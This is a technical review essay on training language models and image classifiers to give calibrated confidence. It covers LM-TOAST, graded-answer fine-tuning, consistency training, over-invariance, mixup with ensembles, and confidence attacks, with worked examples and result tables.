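In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) had GPT-3 answer arithmetic questions such as 952 − 55. They appended "True/false" to each answer and trained the model on about 10,000 graded additions and subtractions to predict which word was correct. They used the probability of "True" as the model's confidence in its answer.

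On multiplication and division, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 7.1%, slightly smaller than the 8.5% from a constant confidence fitted to the training set. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, the gap was 38.4%, larger than the constant's 31.1%. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training questions and 65% on the questions with several right answers, but its trained confidence stayed far too low.

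Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models with up to 52 billion parameters to predict whether they could answer a question, before seeing any answer. For each trivia question, they drew 30 answers from the model and graded them. If 20 were right, the training set included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so the loss for that question was lowest at a confidence of two thirds.

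The largest models were very well calibrated on new trivia questions. The next table shows how the 52-billion-parameter model did on other tasks after training on trivia alone and after training on every listed task except GSM8k, a set of math word problems.

| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, wider training | Brier, wider training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
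| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Completing stories (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The trivia-trained model already ranked arithmetic questions well, and wider training mostly corrected the level of its confidence. On LAMBADA its confidence was uniformly low, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 50% would give. So a model can learn confidence from graded answers, but they need to come from the kind of task it will be used on.

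*A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) extended methods that train confidence as a separate task and found that they greatly reduced confidence in wrong predictions. However, it assumed a large supply of unused labelled data, which few projects have.

### How LM-TOAST works

In *Making Pre-trained Language Models both Task-solvers and Self-calibrators*, Chen, Wang and Ji (2023) try to do without the extra data. Their method, LM-TOAST, takes graded examples from the ordinary training set and perturbs the inputs to make more of them. They tested it on T5, an early language model that they fine-tuned for one classification task at a time, so their results describe a much older kind of model than those in use today.

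The training used 24,000 reviews of food sold on Amazon. An invented example is "The tea came quickly but has no taste", for which the correct label is "bad".

The algorithm first identifies the model's errors. A model makes few errors on examples it was trained on, so Chen and colleagues split the training set in half, train a model on each half, and use each model to label the other half. Suppose the model not trained on the tea review labels it "good". The resulting calibration example consists of the review, the prediction "good" and the verdict "False". Splitting the data into more than two parts took more computation and brought no clear benefit.

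Most of the verdicts will be "True". If a tenth of the predictions are wrong, the 24,000 reviews give 21,600 right predictions and 2,400 wrong ones. The algorithm keeps all the wrong predictions, including the one for the tea review, and only 2,400 of the right ones. In pilot experiments with a fixed number of calibration examples, an even split worked best. Adding more examples of only one kind hardly helped.

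Next, the algorithm makes altered copies of the texts whose predictions were wrong, using random edits much like the four kinds that Wei and Zou used. Deleting "quickly" from the example gives "The tea came but has no taste." The copy keeps the old prediction, "good". In their introduction, Chen and colleagues call this "adversarial data augmentation", a loose use of the term, since the edits are random.

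The final model then trains on two tasks at once. In the main task, it completes "It was ..." with "bad", "good" or "neutral", and should choose "bad" for the tea review. In the calibration task, it reads the review again, followed by the statement that the predicted sentiment is "good", and should label that prediction "False" rather than "True".

The altered copy comes in only through a consistency loss, an idea that Chen and colleagues took from virtual adversarial training for text. It is the KL divergence between the True-or-False probabilities for the original review and those for its copy. With the weight they chose, the full loss is

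$$L = L_{\text{task}} + L_{\text{calibration}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{consistency}}$$

Suppose the model gives "bad" a probability of 0.6 in the main task. Its task loss is $-\log 0.6 = 0.511$. If it gives "True" a probability of 0.3 in the calibration task, the calibration loss is $-\log 0.7 = 0.357$. If it gives "True" a probability of 0.6 on the perturbed copy, the KL divergence is 0.184, which adds 0.018 after weighting. The total loss is 0.886, and about 2% of it comes from the perturbed copy.

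The methods in the previous section applied the consistency loss to the predictions. Here, the loss keeps the confidence assigned to a prediction stable while allowing the prediction itself to change.

In use, the model classifies a new review and then answers the True-or-False question about its own classification. The probability it assigns to "True" is its confidence.

The final model is trained to judge predictions from two earlier models, but in use it judges its own. During training it also learns the correct labels of the same reviews. Once it has learned that the tea review is "bad", it can reject "good" by comparing the two words, without learning where it tends to fail. On a new review, this shortcut would always give "True", because the model would be comparing its own prediction with itself. The results below suggest that T5 learned more than this shortcut, but the training data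 do not require it to.

### Why the altered copies carry no verdict of their own

A simpler method would be to treat the altered tea review as another labelled example, with the verdict "False". Chen and colleagues tried this and found that it had little effect or made confidence worse, though they give no figures. They blame the limited variety and quality of the edited text.

A poor edit can make the copy's verdict wrong. If the random edit in the example deletes "no" instead of "quickly", the review becomes "The tea came quickly but has taste." The prediction "good" is then arguably right, but the copy would keep the verdict "False" and count as much as a real error. The consistency loss does not fix this, since it still pulls the damaged copy towards the original. But it has a tenth of the weight, and its target is the model's current probability, which is less extreme than "False".

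Mixing may have failed for a second, untested reason. All the altered copies come from wrong predictions, so if each one had the verdict "False", the model could learn that garbled text means a wrong prediction, which would not help it judge clean text.

### The gap between right and wrong answers

Chen and colleagues measured AUROC and the difference in mean confidence between right and wrong predictions. They trained models on Amazon reviews, on online comments labelled for toxicity (Civil Comments), and on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They also tested each trained model on two datasets from other sources. All figures are percentages or percentage points, averaged over three runs. "Original" means T5's ordinary output probability.

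| Test set | AUROC, original | AUROC, LM-TOAST | Confidence gap, original | Confidence gap, LM-TOAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 85.80 | 87.44 | 15.18 | 42.46 |
| SST-5 (film reviews) | 79.14 | 79.32 | 16.56 | 26.37 |
| SemEval (tweets) | 71.68 | 73.17 | 12.68 | 20.21 |
| Civil Comments | 90.33 | 92.01 | 14.23 | 51.38 |
| Hate Speech | 62.80 | 65.55 | 2.74 | 12.57 |
| Implicit Hate | 65.99 | 65.99 | 3.63 | 17.29 |
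| MNLI | 82.08 | 82.74 | 12.25 | 33.53 |
| HANS | 51.14 | 60.60 | 2.59 | 11.19 |
| ANLI | 44.14 | 43.97 | −2.31 | −6.69 |

The confidence gaps grew much larger, but the ranking barely improved. AUROC rose by about 2 points on average, or by 1 point without HANS, a set of sentence pairs built by fixed rules to catch models that rely on superficial cues. Except on HANS, every gain was within two standard deviations, measured across the noisier method's runs.

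LM-TOAST clearly fails on ANLI. The AUROC there is below 50, which means that wrong predictions tend to have higher confidence than right ones, and LM-TOAST widened that gap. Chen and colleagues point to the way ANLI was made, with people writing items to exploit models' weaknesses. Errors on MNLI teach a model which ordinary items are hard, but they are a poor guide to items designed to look easy and mislead.

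LM-TOAST did better at spotting automated attacks. For each of five attack methods, Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 altered comments that fooled a trained T5 model, then measured how often an ordinary comment received higher confidence than an attacked one. This AUROC rose from 83.54% to 87.96% for HotFlip, the letter-swapping attack, and by 3 to 10 points for the other four. The test measures how well confidence separates clean text from altered text, not right answers from wrong ones, so a model that had learned to give garbled text low confidence would do well on it.

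### Which steps mattered

Chen and colleagues removed one step at a time and retested on the three sentiment datasets. Each cell shows AUROC, then the confidence gap.

| Version | Amazon | SST-5 | SemEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full LM-TOAST | 87.44, 42.46 | 79.32, 26.37 | 73.17, 20.21 |
| One 9:1 split in place of cross-annotation | 87.35, 27.72 | 66.96, 8.20 | 72.41, 8.11 |
| No down-sampling | 81.50, 19.45 | 77.03, 20.46 | 71.69, 15.90 |
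| No altered copies | 84.37, 37.88 | 74.14, 19.73 | 74.09, 17.76 |
| Consistency weight of 1 in place of 0.1 | 80.56, 17.57 | 77.92, 29.34 | 75.18, 22.10 |

Without the altered copies, AUROC fell by 3 points on Amazon and 5 on SST-5, and rose by 1 on SemEval. Only the SST-5 change clearly exceeds the variation between runs. Still, that drop weakens the view that the benefit comes from the graded answers and that the altered copies only supplement them. On Amazon and SST-5, the version without altered copies ranked predictions worse than T5's original probabilities, which had AUROCs of 85.80 and 79.14. The calibration task beat those probabilities, which require no extra training, only when it included the altered copies.

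Giving the copies more weight had mixed results. At a consistency weight of 1, LM-TOAST did much worse on Amazon, which it had trained on, but had the best ranking on SemEval and the widest confidence gaps on both unfamiliar datasets.

Cross-annotation mattered most on SST-5. A single split yields graded predictions for only a tenth of the training reviews, so at an error rate of 10% it would yield about 240 mistakes, compared with 2,400 from cross-annotation. The result fits the claim that mistakes are what is scarce when training confidence.

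### Better separation is not calibration

Chen and colleagues call these results "calibration performance", but chose not to report ECE because they were mostly interested in relative confidence. Like AUROC, the confidence gap does not measure calibration. In their results, temperature scaling, which adds no information about individual answers, left AUROC unchanged but reduced the gap on SST-5 from 16.56 to 10.63.

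There is also reason to expect LM-TOAST's confidence to be badly calibrated as it stands. The log-loss argument assumed that right and wrong answers appear in training as often as in use, and down-sampling breaks this assumption. If training keeps only a share $r$ of the right answers in a group, the loss is lowest at

$$p=\frac{rq}{rq+1-q}$$

If 90% of predictions are right and one in nine of the right ones is kept, $r$ is 1/9. Predictions that are right 90% of the time should then get a confidence of 0.5.

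The same shift can widen the confidence gap without making the model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model has 90% accuracy overall and can sort inputs only into easy and hard. Easy inputs account for 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. The table compares the best confidence scores after training on the natural mix with those after training on an even mix.

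| | Natural mix | Even mix |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on easy inputs | 0.973 | 0.80 |
| Confidence on hard inputs | 0.692 | 0.20 |
| Mean confidence when right | 0.917 | 0.68 |
| Mean confidence when wrong | 0.748 | 0.32 |
| Confidence gap | 0.168 | 0.36 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.256 |

The gap more than doubles, the ranking stays the same, and perfect calibration turns into heavy underconfidence. This could explain much of the increase from 15 to 42 on Amazon. In the ablation, the gap fell to 19 without down-sampling, which is consistent with this explanation. But AUROC fell too, so down-sampling must have done more than shift the level of confidence.

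The error would be easy to correct by adding $\log(1/r)$, here $\log 9$, to the log-odds of every confidence score, which turns 0.80 back into 0.973 and 0.20 into 0.692. Temperature scaling cannot correct it, because dividing the log-odds by a constant leaves a confidence of 0.5 unchanged.

Chen and colleagues also state that LM-TOAST maintains accuracy on the main task, but none of their tables report that accuracy. They do plot accuracy against a confidence threshold below which the system withholds its answer. At a threshold of zero the system answers everything, so the left end of each curve is its plain accuracy. The accuracy scales start at 91% for Amazon, 90% for Civil Comments and 86% for MNLI. Accuracy therefore did not collapse, but the paper prints no figures that would show whether it fell by a point.

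The missing figures also make their practical tests harder to interpret. When the system had to be right on 95% of the items it answered, LM-TOAST raised the share it could answer from 89.8% to 91.3% on Amazon reviews and from 84.7% to 88.0% on Civil Comments. In another test, a small T5 model passed its low-confidence items to a larger one, and Chen and colleagues report that LM-TOAST improved accuracy at every threshold. If that includes a threshold of zero, where the small model answers every item itself, then LM-TOAST also improved the small model's plain accuracy. Some of the benefit may therefore come from better answers instead of better confidence.

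### Later tests on larger models

No later study appears to have repeated LM-TOAST as a whole, but several have worked on the calibration task. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) had LLaMA-2 and Mistral models with 7 to 13 billion parameters answer questions from 16 datasets, graded about 20,000 of the answers, and fine-tuned the models to predict whether an answer was right. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, fine-tuning improved both ECE and AUROC over prompting, for multiple-choice questions and for questions that required a written answer.

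The ECE figures were measured after temperature scaling on held-out data, so they reflect the combined effect of training and scaling. Prompting methods stayed poorly calibrated even after scaling.

About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the simpler methods, and the benefit of more data tapered off after about 5,000. Chen and colleagues had listed the need for many examples as a limitation of their method. If larger models can learn from 1,000 examples, there is less need to create more through random edits, except on tasks where a model rarely makes mistakes.

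Kapoor and colleagues also used a KL penalty, but theirs compares the fine-tuned model with the original on the same input, to keep the fine-tuned model from drifting. This time, the penalty improved calibration much more than ranking. Average ECE fell from 29.9% to 10.8%, while AUROC rose only from 70.2% to 71.6%.

One aim of LM-TOAST is for a single model to both answer questions and judge its answers. Kapoor and colleagues leave this open by using separate weights for the two tasks. They expect that combining them would be hard, because the right judgments change as the model's answers change.

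Other researchers have changed the task. *R-Tuning* (2023) fine-tunes models to decline questions beyond their knowledge, and reports higher accuracy on the questions they do answer. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (2025) trains a model's probability of answering "Yes" when asked if its answer is correct, but generates the target confidences without reference answers. This method needs no grading, but its loss is no longer guaranteed to be lowest when the model's confidence equals its true accuracy.

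Researchers also disagree about whether models need training to give calibrated confidence. Kadavath and colleagues found that, without fine-tuning, their largest model judged its own answers with reasonable calibration when the prompt contained 20 graded examples, but poorly without them. Kapoor and colleagues tested prompts without graded examples and found that calibration did not improve as models grew more accurate. The two results are compatible if a few graded answers in the prompt can partly substitute for fine-tuning. Both give the model outside information about correctness.

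### What the model learns

A model could do well on the calibration task by learning which inputs are hard, without checking the answer. That would still help a user decide which reviews to send to a person. But the model would assign equal confidence to a right and a wrong answer to the same question, and it would fail on inputs that only look easy.

T5 seems to have mainly judged the difficulty of each input, as Chen and colleagues concluded from pilot experiments. On Amazon reviews, the AUROC was 89.4% when the calibration task included both the review and the prediction, and 84.1% when it included only the review. On MNLI, leaving out the prediction made no real difference (79.2% against 78.8%).

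Kapoor and colleagues ran a stricter test on larger models. They kept the record of which questions the model had answered correctly, but replaced its answers in the training data with wrong ones, so that only the question could help predict whether the model had been right. The resulting confidence estimates were surprisingly good, but clearly worse than with the real answers. Question difficulty therefore explains much, but not all, of what these models learn.

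A model that can judge which of its answers are correct need not be using self-knowledge. Mistral 7B ranked LLaMA-2 7B's answers by correctness better than LLaMA-2 7B did. Kadavath and colleagues compared two equally capable models with different training data and found that each predicted its own successes only slightly better than the other's. The clearest evidence of self-knowledge comes from a different task. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained Llama 70B to predict features of its own output, such as the second character of a reply, and its calibration error fell from 23.0 to 8.7. Training on another model's behaviour reduced the error only to 21.3. A model can more easily use self-knowledge to predict what it will write than to predict whether it will be true, because the truth depends on facts outside the model.

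## The case that stability can leave calibration unchanged or worse

Suppose a model answers 70% of a set of questions correctly and has a confidence of 0.95 in its answer under every paraphrase. Its confidence is 25 points too high, but its consistency loss is zero, so consistency training would not correct the error. In general, if a model's confidence is the same across paraphrases, any rescaled version of it is too, so the consistency loss is zero whether or not the confidence matches the model's accuracy.

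Consistency training can spread overconfidence from the original questions to their paraphrases. Suppose a model gives the same answers to both, with an accuracy of 0.70, but its average confidence is 0.95 on the originals and 0.75 on the paraphrases. Virtual adversarial training and Unsupervised Data Augmentation hold the output on the original input fixed and pull the output on the altered version towards it. If the two outputs end up matching, confidence on the paraphrases rises to 0.95 while accuracy stays the same, so the gap between them grows from 0.05 to 0.25.

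A loss that moves both outputs, like the one in AugMix, can cause underconfidence instead. For example, a model might be right 95% of the time on both the originals and the altered copies, with confidence 0.95 on the originals and 0.60 on the copies. If training moves both confidences to 0.775, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from zero to 0.175 on the originals and shrinks from 0.35 to 0.175 on the copies. The ECE over both sets together stays at 0.175.

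Ruling out these outcomes requires information about which answers are correct. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, accepts this for calibration. In its other examples, the model can compute the training target itself, but measuring a model's accuracy on a question requires correct answers from an outside source.

Current language models make stable mistakes. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) drew three extra answers to each trivia question from a DeepSeek model and a Claude Sonnet model. All three repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, including a wrong account of where ambulances originated. These numbers are small, and the extra answers came from repeated sampling rather than paraphrased questions. Averaging over prompts does not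 remove overconfidence. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), stated confidence averaged over prompt variants was 60 to 78 points above accuracy.

### Over-invariance

A model can also be stable when it should not be. Suppose it is 95% confident that a child can safely take 5 mg of a drug, and equally confident when the question says 50 mg. This model is over-invariant, because its output stays the same when a change to the input alters the correct answer. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) identified this failure in several types of deep network.

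Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that training for stability can make a model worse. They worked with MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. For each image, they found the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for slight rotations and shifts, and altered the original to resemble it. Changing 20 pixels was enough to turn one 3 into a 5. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits.

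In a test on 100 altered images of digits, no pixel could change by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. At least 70% of the human readers agreed on a new digit for only 21 of the images, a small sample for comparing networks. An ordinary network agreed with the readers on 33% of those 21 images, while a network adversarially trained to withstand changes of that size agreed on none.

Another network was mathematically proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of the test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On 100 images altered within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human readers on only 63%. On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with the readers on 12%. The proof was sound, but changes within the limit could turn one digit into another, so the network was guaranteed to be stable on some images where it should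 have changed its answer.

Choosing a smaller limit does not fully solve this, because a harmless change, such as shifting a digit sideways, can alter more pixels than a change of meaning does. When Tramèr and colleagues tested networks on larger changes, those trained to withstand changes of up to 0.2 were still more over-invariant than the ordinary network. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary one.

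A network can be over-invariant and still have high accuracy and low ECE on the standard MNIST test set, because the digits are centred and tidy and hardly any two images of different digits are close enough to expose the failure. Tramèr and colleagues measured only predicted labels, but if the network's confidence also stays high when a 3 becomes a 5, the network is highly confident in a wrong answer.

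Text models have the same two failures. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) calls them "fickleness", when the answer changes but the meaning does not, and "obstinacy", when the answer stays the same but the meaning changes. It proposes training against both. Obstinacy can arise without training for stability. In *DuReader_robust* (2020), Chinese reading-comprehension models lost more accuracy on tests of over-stability than on paraphrased questions. Consistency training with poor paraphrases could increase obstinacy.

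### Mixup and softened labels

Some perturbations change the label on purpose. Mixup blends two training examples, $x_i$ and $x_j$, and blends their labels in the same proportion. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation*, give the formula as

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.7$, a photograph of a cat and one of a dog become a faint double image whose label is 70% cat and 30% dog.

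Mixup trains a network on blends of two images and their labels, whereas a consistency loss trains it to give the same output on every version of an input. Mixup still shows how training on perturbed inputs can cause underconfidence. If the blending weight $\lambda$ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1 and the two images have different labels, the larger share of the blended label averages 0.75. The network is therefore rarely trained to be fully confident, and it tends to become less confident on ordinary images too.

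Label smoothing has a similar effect without changing the image. It moves a fixed share of each label's probability to the other classes, so a "cat" label might become 90% cat and 10% everything else. A network that learns these targets exactly has a confidence of 0.9. If it gets 97% of its answers right, it is underconfident by 7 percentage points.

Lowering confidence improves calibration when a network is overconfident. Individual image classifiers often are, and earlier studies found that mixup improved their calibration. But if something else has already lowered confidence, lowering it further can make calibration worse.

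### Ensembles combined with mixup

Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) found in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration* that using ensembles and mixup together made calibration worse, although each method usually improves it on its own.

Averaging several networks lowers confidence whenever they disagree about the top answer. If network $m$ of $M$ gives class $k$ a probability of $p_k^{(m)}$, then

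$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k p_k^{(m)}$$

The left side is the ensemble's confidence and the right side is the average confidence of its members. Suppose one network gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The members' confidences average 0.75, but averaging their predictions gives the ensemble a confidence of only 0.65, in "cat". Ensembles also tend to be more accurate than their members, which pushes them further towards underconfidence.

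Suppose a single network's confidence is 6 points too high, and that mixup and ensembling each lower it by 5. Using either method alone leaves confidence 1 point too high, but using both leaves it 4 points too low. Wen and colleagues call this "compounding under-confidence".

Mixup raised accuracy but worsened ECE on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for all three kinds of ensemble tested, which all used the same large image network. BatchEnsemble has four members that share most of their weights, a deep ensemble has four separately trained networks, and the third kind runs one network 20 times with random parts switched off. The table gives the ECE for BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble on clean and corrupted test images.

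| Ensemble and training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | 1.8% | 2.8% | 12.9% | 19.1% |
| BatchEnsemble, mixup | 6.4% | 9.7% | 9.3% | 8.8% |
| BatchEnsemble, CAMixup | 1.2% | 2.3% | 9.7% | 8.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.8% | 2.1% | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Deep ensemble, mixup | 6.2% | 9.4% | 8.0% | 8.9% |
| Deep ensemble, CAMixup | 1.9% | 5.2% | 4.4% | 8.6% |
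| Deep ensemble, AugMix | 0.6% | 5.1% | 3.3% | 6.7% |

Mixup more than tripled the ECE on clean images but lowered it on corrupted ones. The networks were overconfident on corrupted images, so lowering their confidence overall helped there. On ImageNet, mixup raised a BatchEnsemble's ECE only from 2.0% to 2.1%.

To check that softened labels were the cause, Wen and colleagues trained ensembles with label smoothing instead. ECE on CIFAR-10 got worse again, especially when they moved 20% or more of each label's probability to other classes.

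Their correction, CAMixup (confidence-adjusted mixup), applies mixup only to classes on which the ensemble is overconfident. After each pass through the training data, it compares accuracy and confidence for every class on a held-out set of labelled images. If the ensemble classifies 98% of ships correctly with an average confidence of 94%, CAMixup turns mixup off for ships in the next pass. If it classifies 90% of cats correctly with an average confidence of 93%, mixup stays on for cats. In practice, cars and ships received mixup in less than 10% of the passes, and cats and dogs in more than 80%.

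CAMixup fully corrected BatchEnsemble's calibration and kept nearly all of the accuracy gain from mixup. It only partly corrected the calibration of deep ensembles, and on CIFAR-100 the ECE was still more than twice that of the ensemble without mixup. CAMixup depends on comparing confidence with correct labels, so its success supports the view that calibration needs feedback about correctness.

### When the labels stay hard

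AugMix is more relevant here because it leaves labels unchanged and uses a consistency loss. Wen and colleagues argue that it can be added to ensembles without harming calibration, and their results mostly support this. With BatchEnsemble, AugMix gave an ECE of 1.0% on CIFAR-10 and 3.0% on CIFAR-100, close to or better than the ensemble alone. Also adding mixup raised these figures to 1.7% and 4.2%.

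But the deep ensemble on CIFAR-100 does not fit the argument. AugMix raised its ECE from 2.1% to 5.1%, about as high as with CAMixup. Softened labels cannot explain this increase, because AugMix does not use them. One possible cause is the two-sided consistency loss, which can lower confidence on clean images by pulling it towards the lower confidence on altered ones. Wen and colleagues did not test this explanation or show whether the ensemble was overconfident or underconfident.

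### Random edits in text

The main evidence from text points to the opposite problem, overconfidence. *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models* (Chen et al., 2022), which preceded LM-TOAST, compared ordinary fine-tuning with several calibration methods, including EDA, Wei and Zou's random word edits.

They fine-tuned two small language models, T5 and RoBERTa, on MNLI, Amazon reviews and Civil Comments, the datasets later used for LM-TOAST, and tested them on the same nine test sets. The altered texts kept their original labels, and training did not include a consistency loss. The table shows the ECE with ordinary fine-tuning and with EDA.

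| Test set | T5 | T5, EDA | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, EDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 8.35% | 9.15% | 9.50% | 11.09% |
| HANS | 37.30% | 39.50% | 39.68% | 38.63% |
| ANLI | 54.27% | 57.11% | 61.14% | 60.66% |
| Amazon | 4.86% | 4.29% | 7.28% | 5.95% |
| SST-5 | 13.52% | 20.20% | 24.05% | 27.34% |
| SemEval | 21.75% | 25.96% | 34.43% | 36.43% |
| Civil Comments | 7.74% | 8.59% | 10.09% | 13.40% |
| Hate Speech | 17.23% | 21.56% | 21.94% | 19.65% |
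| Implicit Hate | 28.83% | 30.97% | 32.02% | 35.14% |

EDA raised ECE on eight of the nine test sets for T5 and on five of the nine for RoBERTa. The average ECE rose from 21.5% to 24.1% for T5 and from 26.7% to 27.6% for RoBERTa. Many of the differences are small, and the tables give no measure of variation between runs, so the RoBERTa results are best read as showing no clear change. T5's calibration also got worse on all three test sets when Chen and colleagues, in a separate experiment, trained it on harder reviews and tested it on easier ones as well. Temperature scaling gave a lower ECE than EDA for both models on every test set in the table.

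Chen and colleagues conclude that augmentation brings no substantial benefit because it does not reduce overconfidence. It made T5 more overconfident. On SemEval, a set of tweets, T5's accuracy rose from 55.0% to 57.3%, but its calibration worsened because its average confidence rose more, from 76.8% to 83.1%. Its confidence in wrong answers also rose, from 69.9% to 76.4%.

Their training experiments suggest why. Confidence kept rising after accuracy had levelled off, as Guo and colleagues had found with image networks. Randomly edited texts with unchanged labels give the model more examples on which the training loss rewards full confidence. This explanation fits the results, but Chen and colleagues did not test it for EDA. Their experiment also had no consistency loss, so it cannot show what happens when a text model is trained directly for stability.

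Other perturbations have done better on text. *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023) describes a 2020 study by Kong and colleagues in which mixup-style examples improved BERT's calibration, both on familiar data and under distribution shift. Unlike EDA, mixup softens the labels, so the contrast may have more to do with the labels than with the difference between text and images.

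### How far the harm can be predicted and corrected

Supporters of perturbed training can reply that harm appears mainly in models that start well calibrated, or when developers combine several methods that lower confidence. Developers can measure calibration before and after training and correct it if necessary.

The evidence supports this reply for methods that lower confidence. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the ensembles were well calibrated on clean images and got worse there, while the same ensembles improved on corrupted images, where they had been overconfident. Among the guard models, the two Granite models that got worse were also the ones that had started with low ECE. But the reply does not apply to random edits in text. T5 started with an ECE of 13.5% on SST-5, a set of film reviews, and EDA's random edits raised it to 20.2% by making an overconfident model more confident.

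So we need to know both a model's initial calibration and which way the training moves its confidence. Initial calibration is not always obvious. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (2020) reports that BERT and RoBERTa were well calibrated after fine-tuning when the test data resembled the training data. Chen and colleagues question that conclusion because a model that is highly confident in every prediction has a low ECE whenever nearly all its predictions are right, but can still be badly overconfident on harder data.

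*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) presents a theory that predicts newer language models will be calibrated after ordinary next-word training or supervised fine-tuning. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or training on human preferences, but does not rule it out. If the theory is right, a method that lowers confidence is more likely to worsen calibration in a model that has had only next-word training than in an overconfident chat model. This is an inference, and the paper did not test perturbed training.

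A developer also needs labelled data that resemble the data the model will be used on. Mixup would have seemed to harm calibration in a test on clean images alone, and to improve it in a test on corrupted images alone. The same correction may not suit both kinds of image.

Detecting over-invariance requires a different test, in which the input is changed in ways that should alter the answer. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) includes such a test because a model that always gives the same output would otherwise look perfectly stable. It tested paraphrases and irrelevant text separately from missing or contradictory evidence. The model's probabilities were largely stable under paraphrase and moved in the expected direction when the evidence changed, but reordering the prompt also affected them.

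Temperature scaling cannot fix a model that fails this test. If the model produces identical scores for the 5 mg and 50 mg questions, dividing both sets by the same number leaves them identical.

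## Whether adversarial examples improve calibration more than ordinary perturbations

Random edits, noise and blended images change an input without regard to their effect on the model's output. An adversarial search looks for the change that most worsens that output. This takes more computation, but it finds inputs on which the model's confidence is badly wrong, so training on them might improve calibration more. The evidence is mixed, partly because the result depends on what the search looks for and what output the model is then trained to give.

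### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss $L$ on the inputs as they are. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst input near each one:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

$f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\epsilon$ is its largest allowed size. Each training step searches for the $\delta$ that maximizes the loss, usually by following the gradient, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at $x+\delta$. Training on random noise replaces the maximum with an average over random perturbations.

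Suppose a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on the original image, 0.93 after typical random noise and 0.30 after the worst perturbation. The log-losses are 0.05, 0.07 and 1.20, so the worst case influences the weights much more.

Adversarial training should lower the model's confidence. Guo and colleagues traced overconfidence to networks that classify nearly all their training examples correctly, and a network trained on attacked examples gets many of them wrong. But the lower confidence can carry over to ordinary inputs. For example, a network might be right on 95% of ordinary images and 55% of attacked ones. If it trains only on attacked images and cannot tell the two kinds apart, its loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.55, which is 40 points too low on ordinary images. Real networks can partly tell them apart, so the actual shortfall should be smaller.

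### Label attacks and confidence attacks

The search in the formula raises the loss, which usually means making the model give a wrong answer. This is a label attack. A confidence attack leaves the predicted label alone and distorts only the probability attached to it. Someone who monitors accuracy alone would not notice a confidence attack. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, give the example of a lender that uses a classifier's confidence to price loans. If an attacker shifts the confidence scores, the lender misjudges its risk even though every predicted label is the same as before. (Language models that state their confidence in words are open to such attacks too.)

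Emde and colleagues tried four confidence attacks on image networks. Two lower or raise the probability of the predicted label. The other two change the probability of the correct label, which the attacker must know. The table shows ECE, calculated with bins that hold equal numbers of predictions. Perturbations were limited to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2/255 for ImageNet. Since no attack changes a predicted label, each network's accuracy is the same in every row.

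| Attack | CIFAR-10, standard training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | ImageNet, standard training | ImageNet, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.06% | 20.69% | 3.70% | 9.03% |
| Lower the predicted label's probability | 11.87% | 25.59% | 25.17% | 13.54% |
| Raise the predicted label's probability | 5.19% | 11.92% | 23.72% | 0.91% |
| Lower the correct label's probability | 18.79% | 23.51% | 47.23% | 11.62% |
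| Raise the correct label's probability | 2.49% | 21.84% | 1.06% | 7.36% |

An attack that lowers the correct label's probability harms the calibration of standard networks the most, because it makes them less confident when right and usually more confident when wrong. The adversarially trained networks changed much less under this attack, which left them far better calibrated than the standard network on ImageNet.

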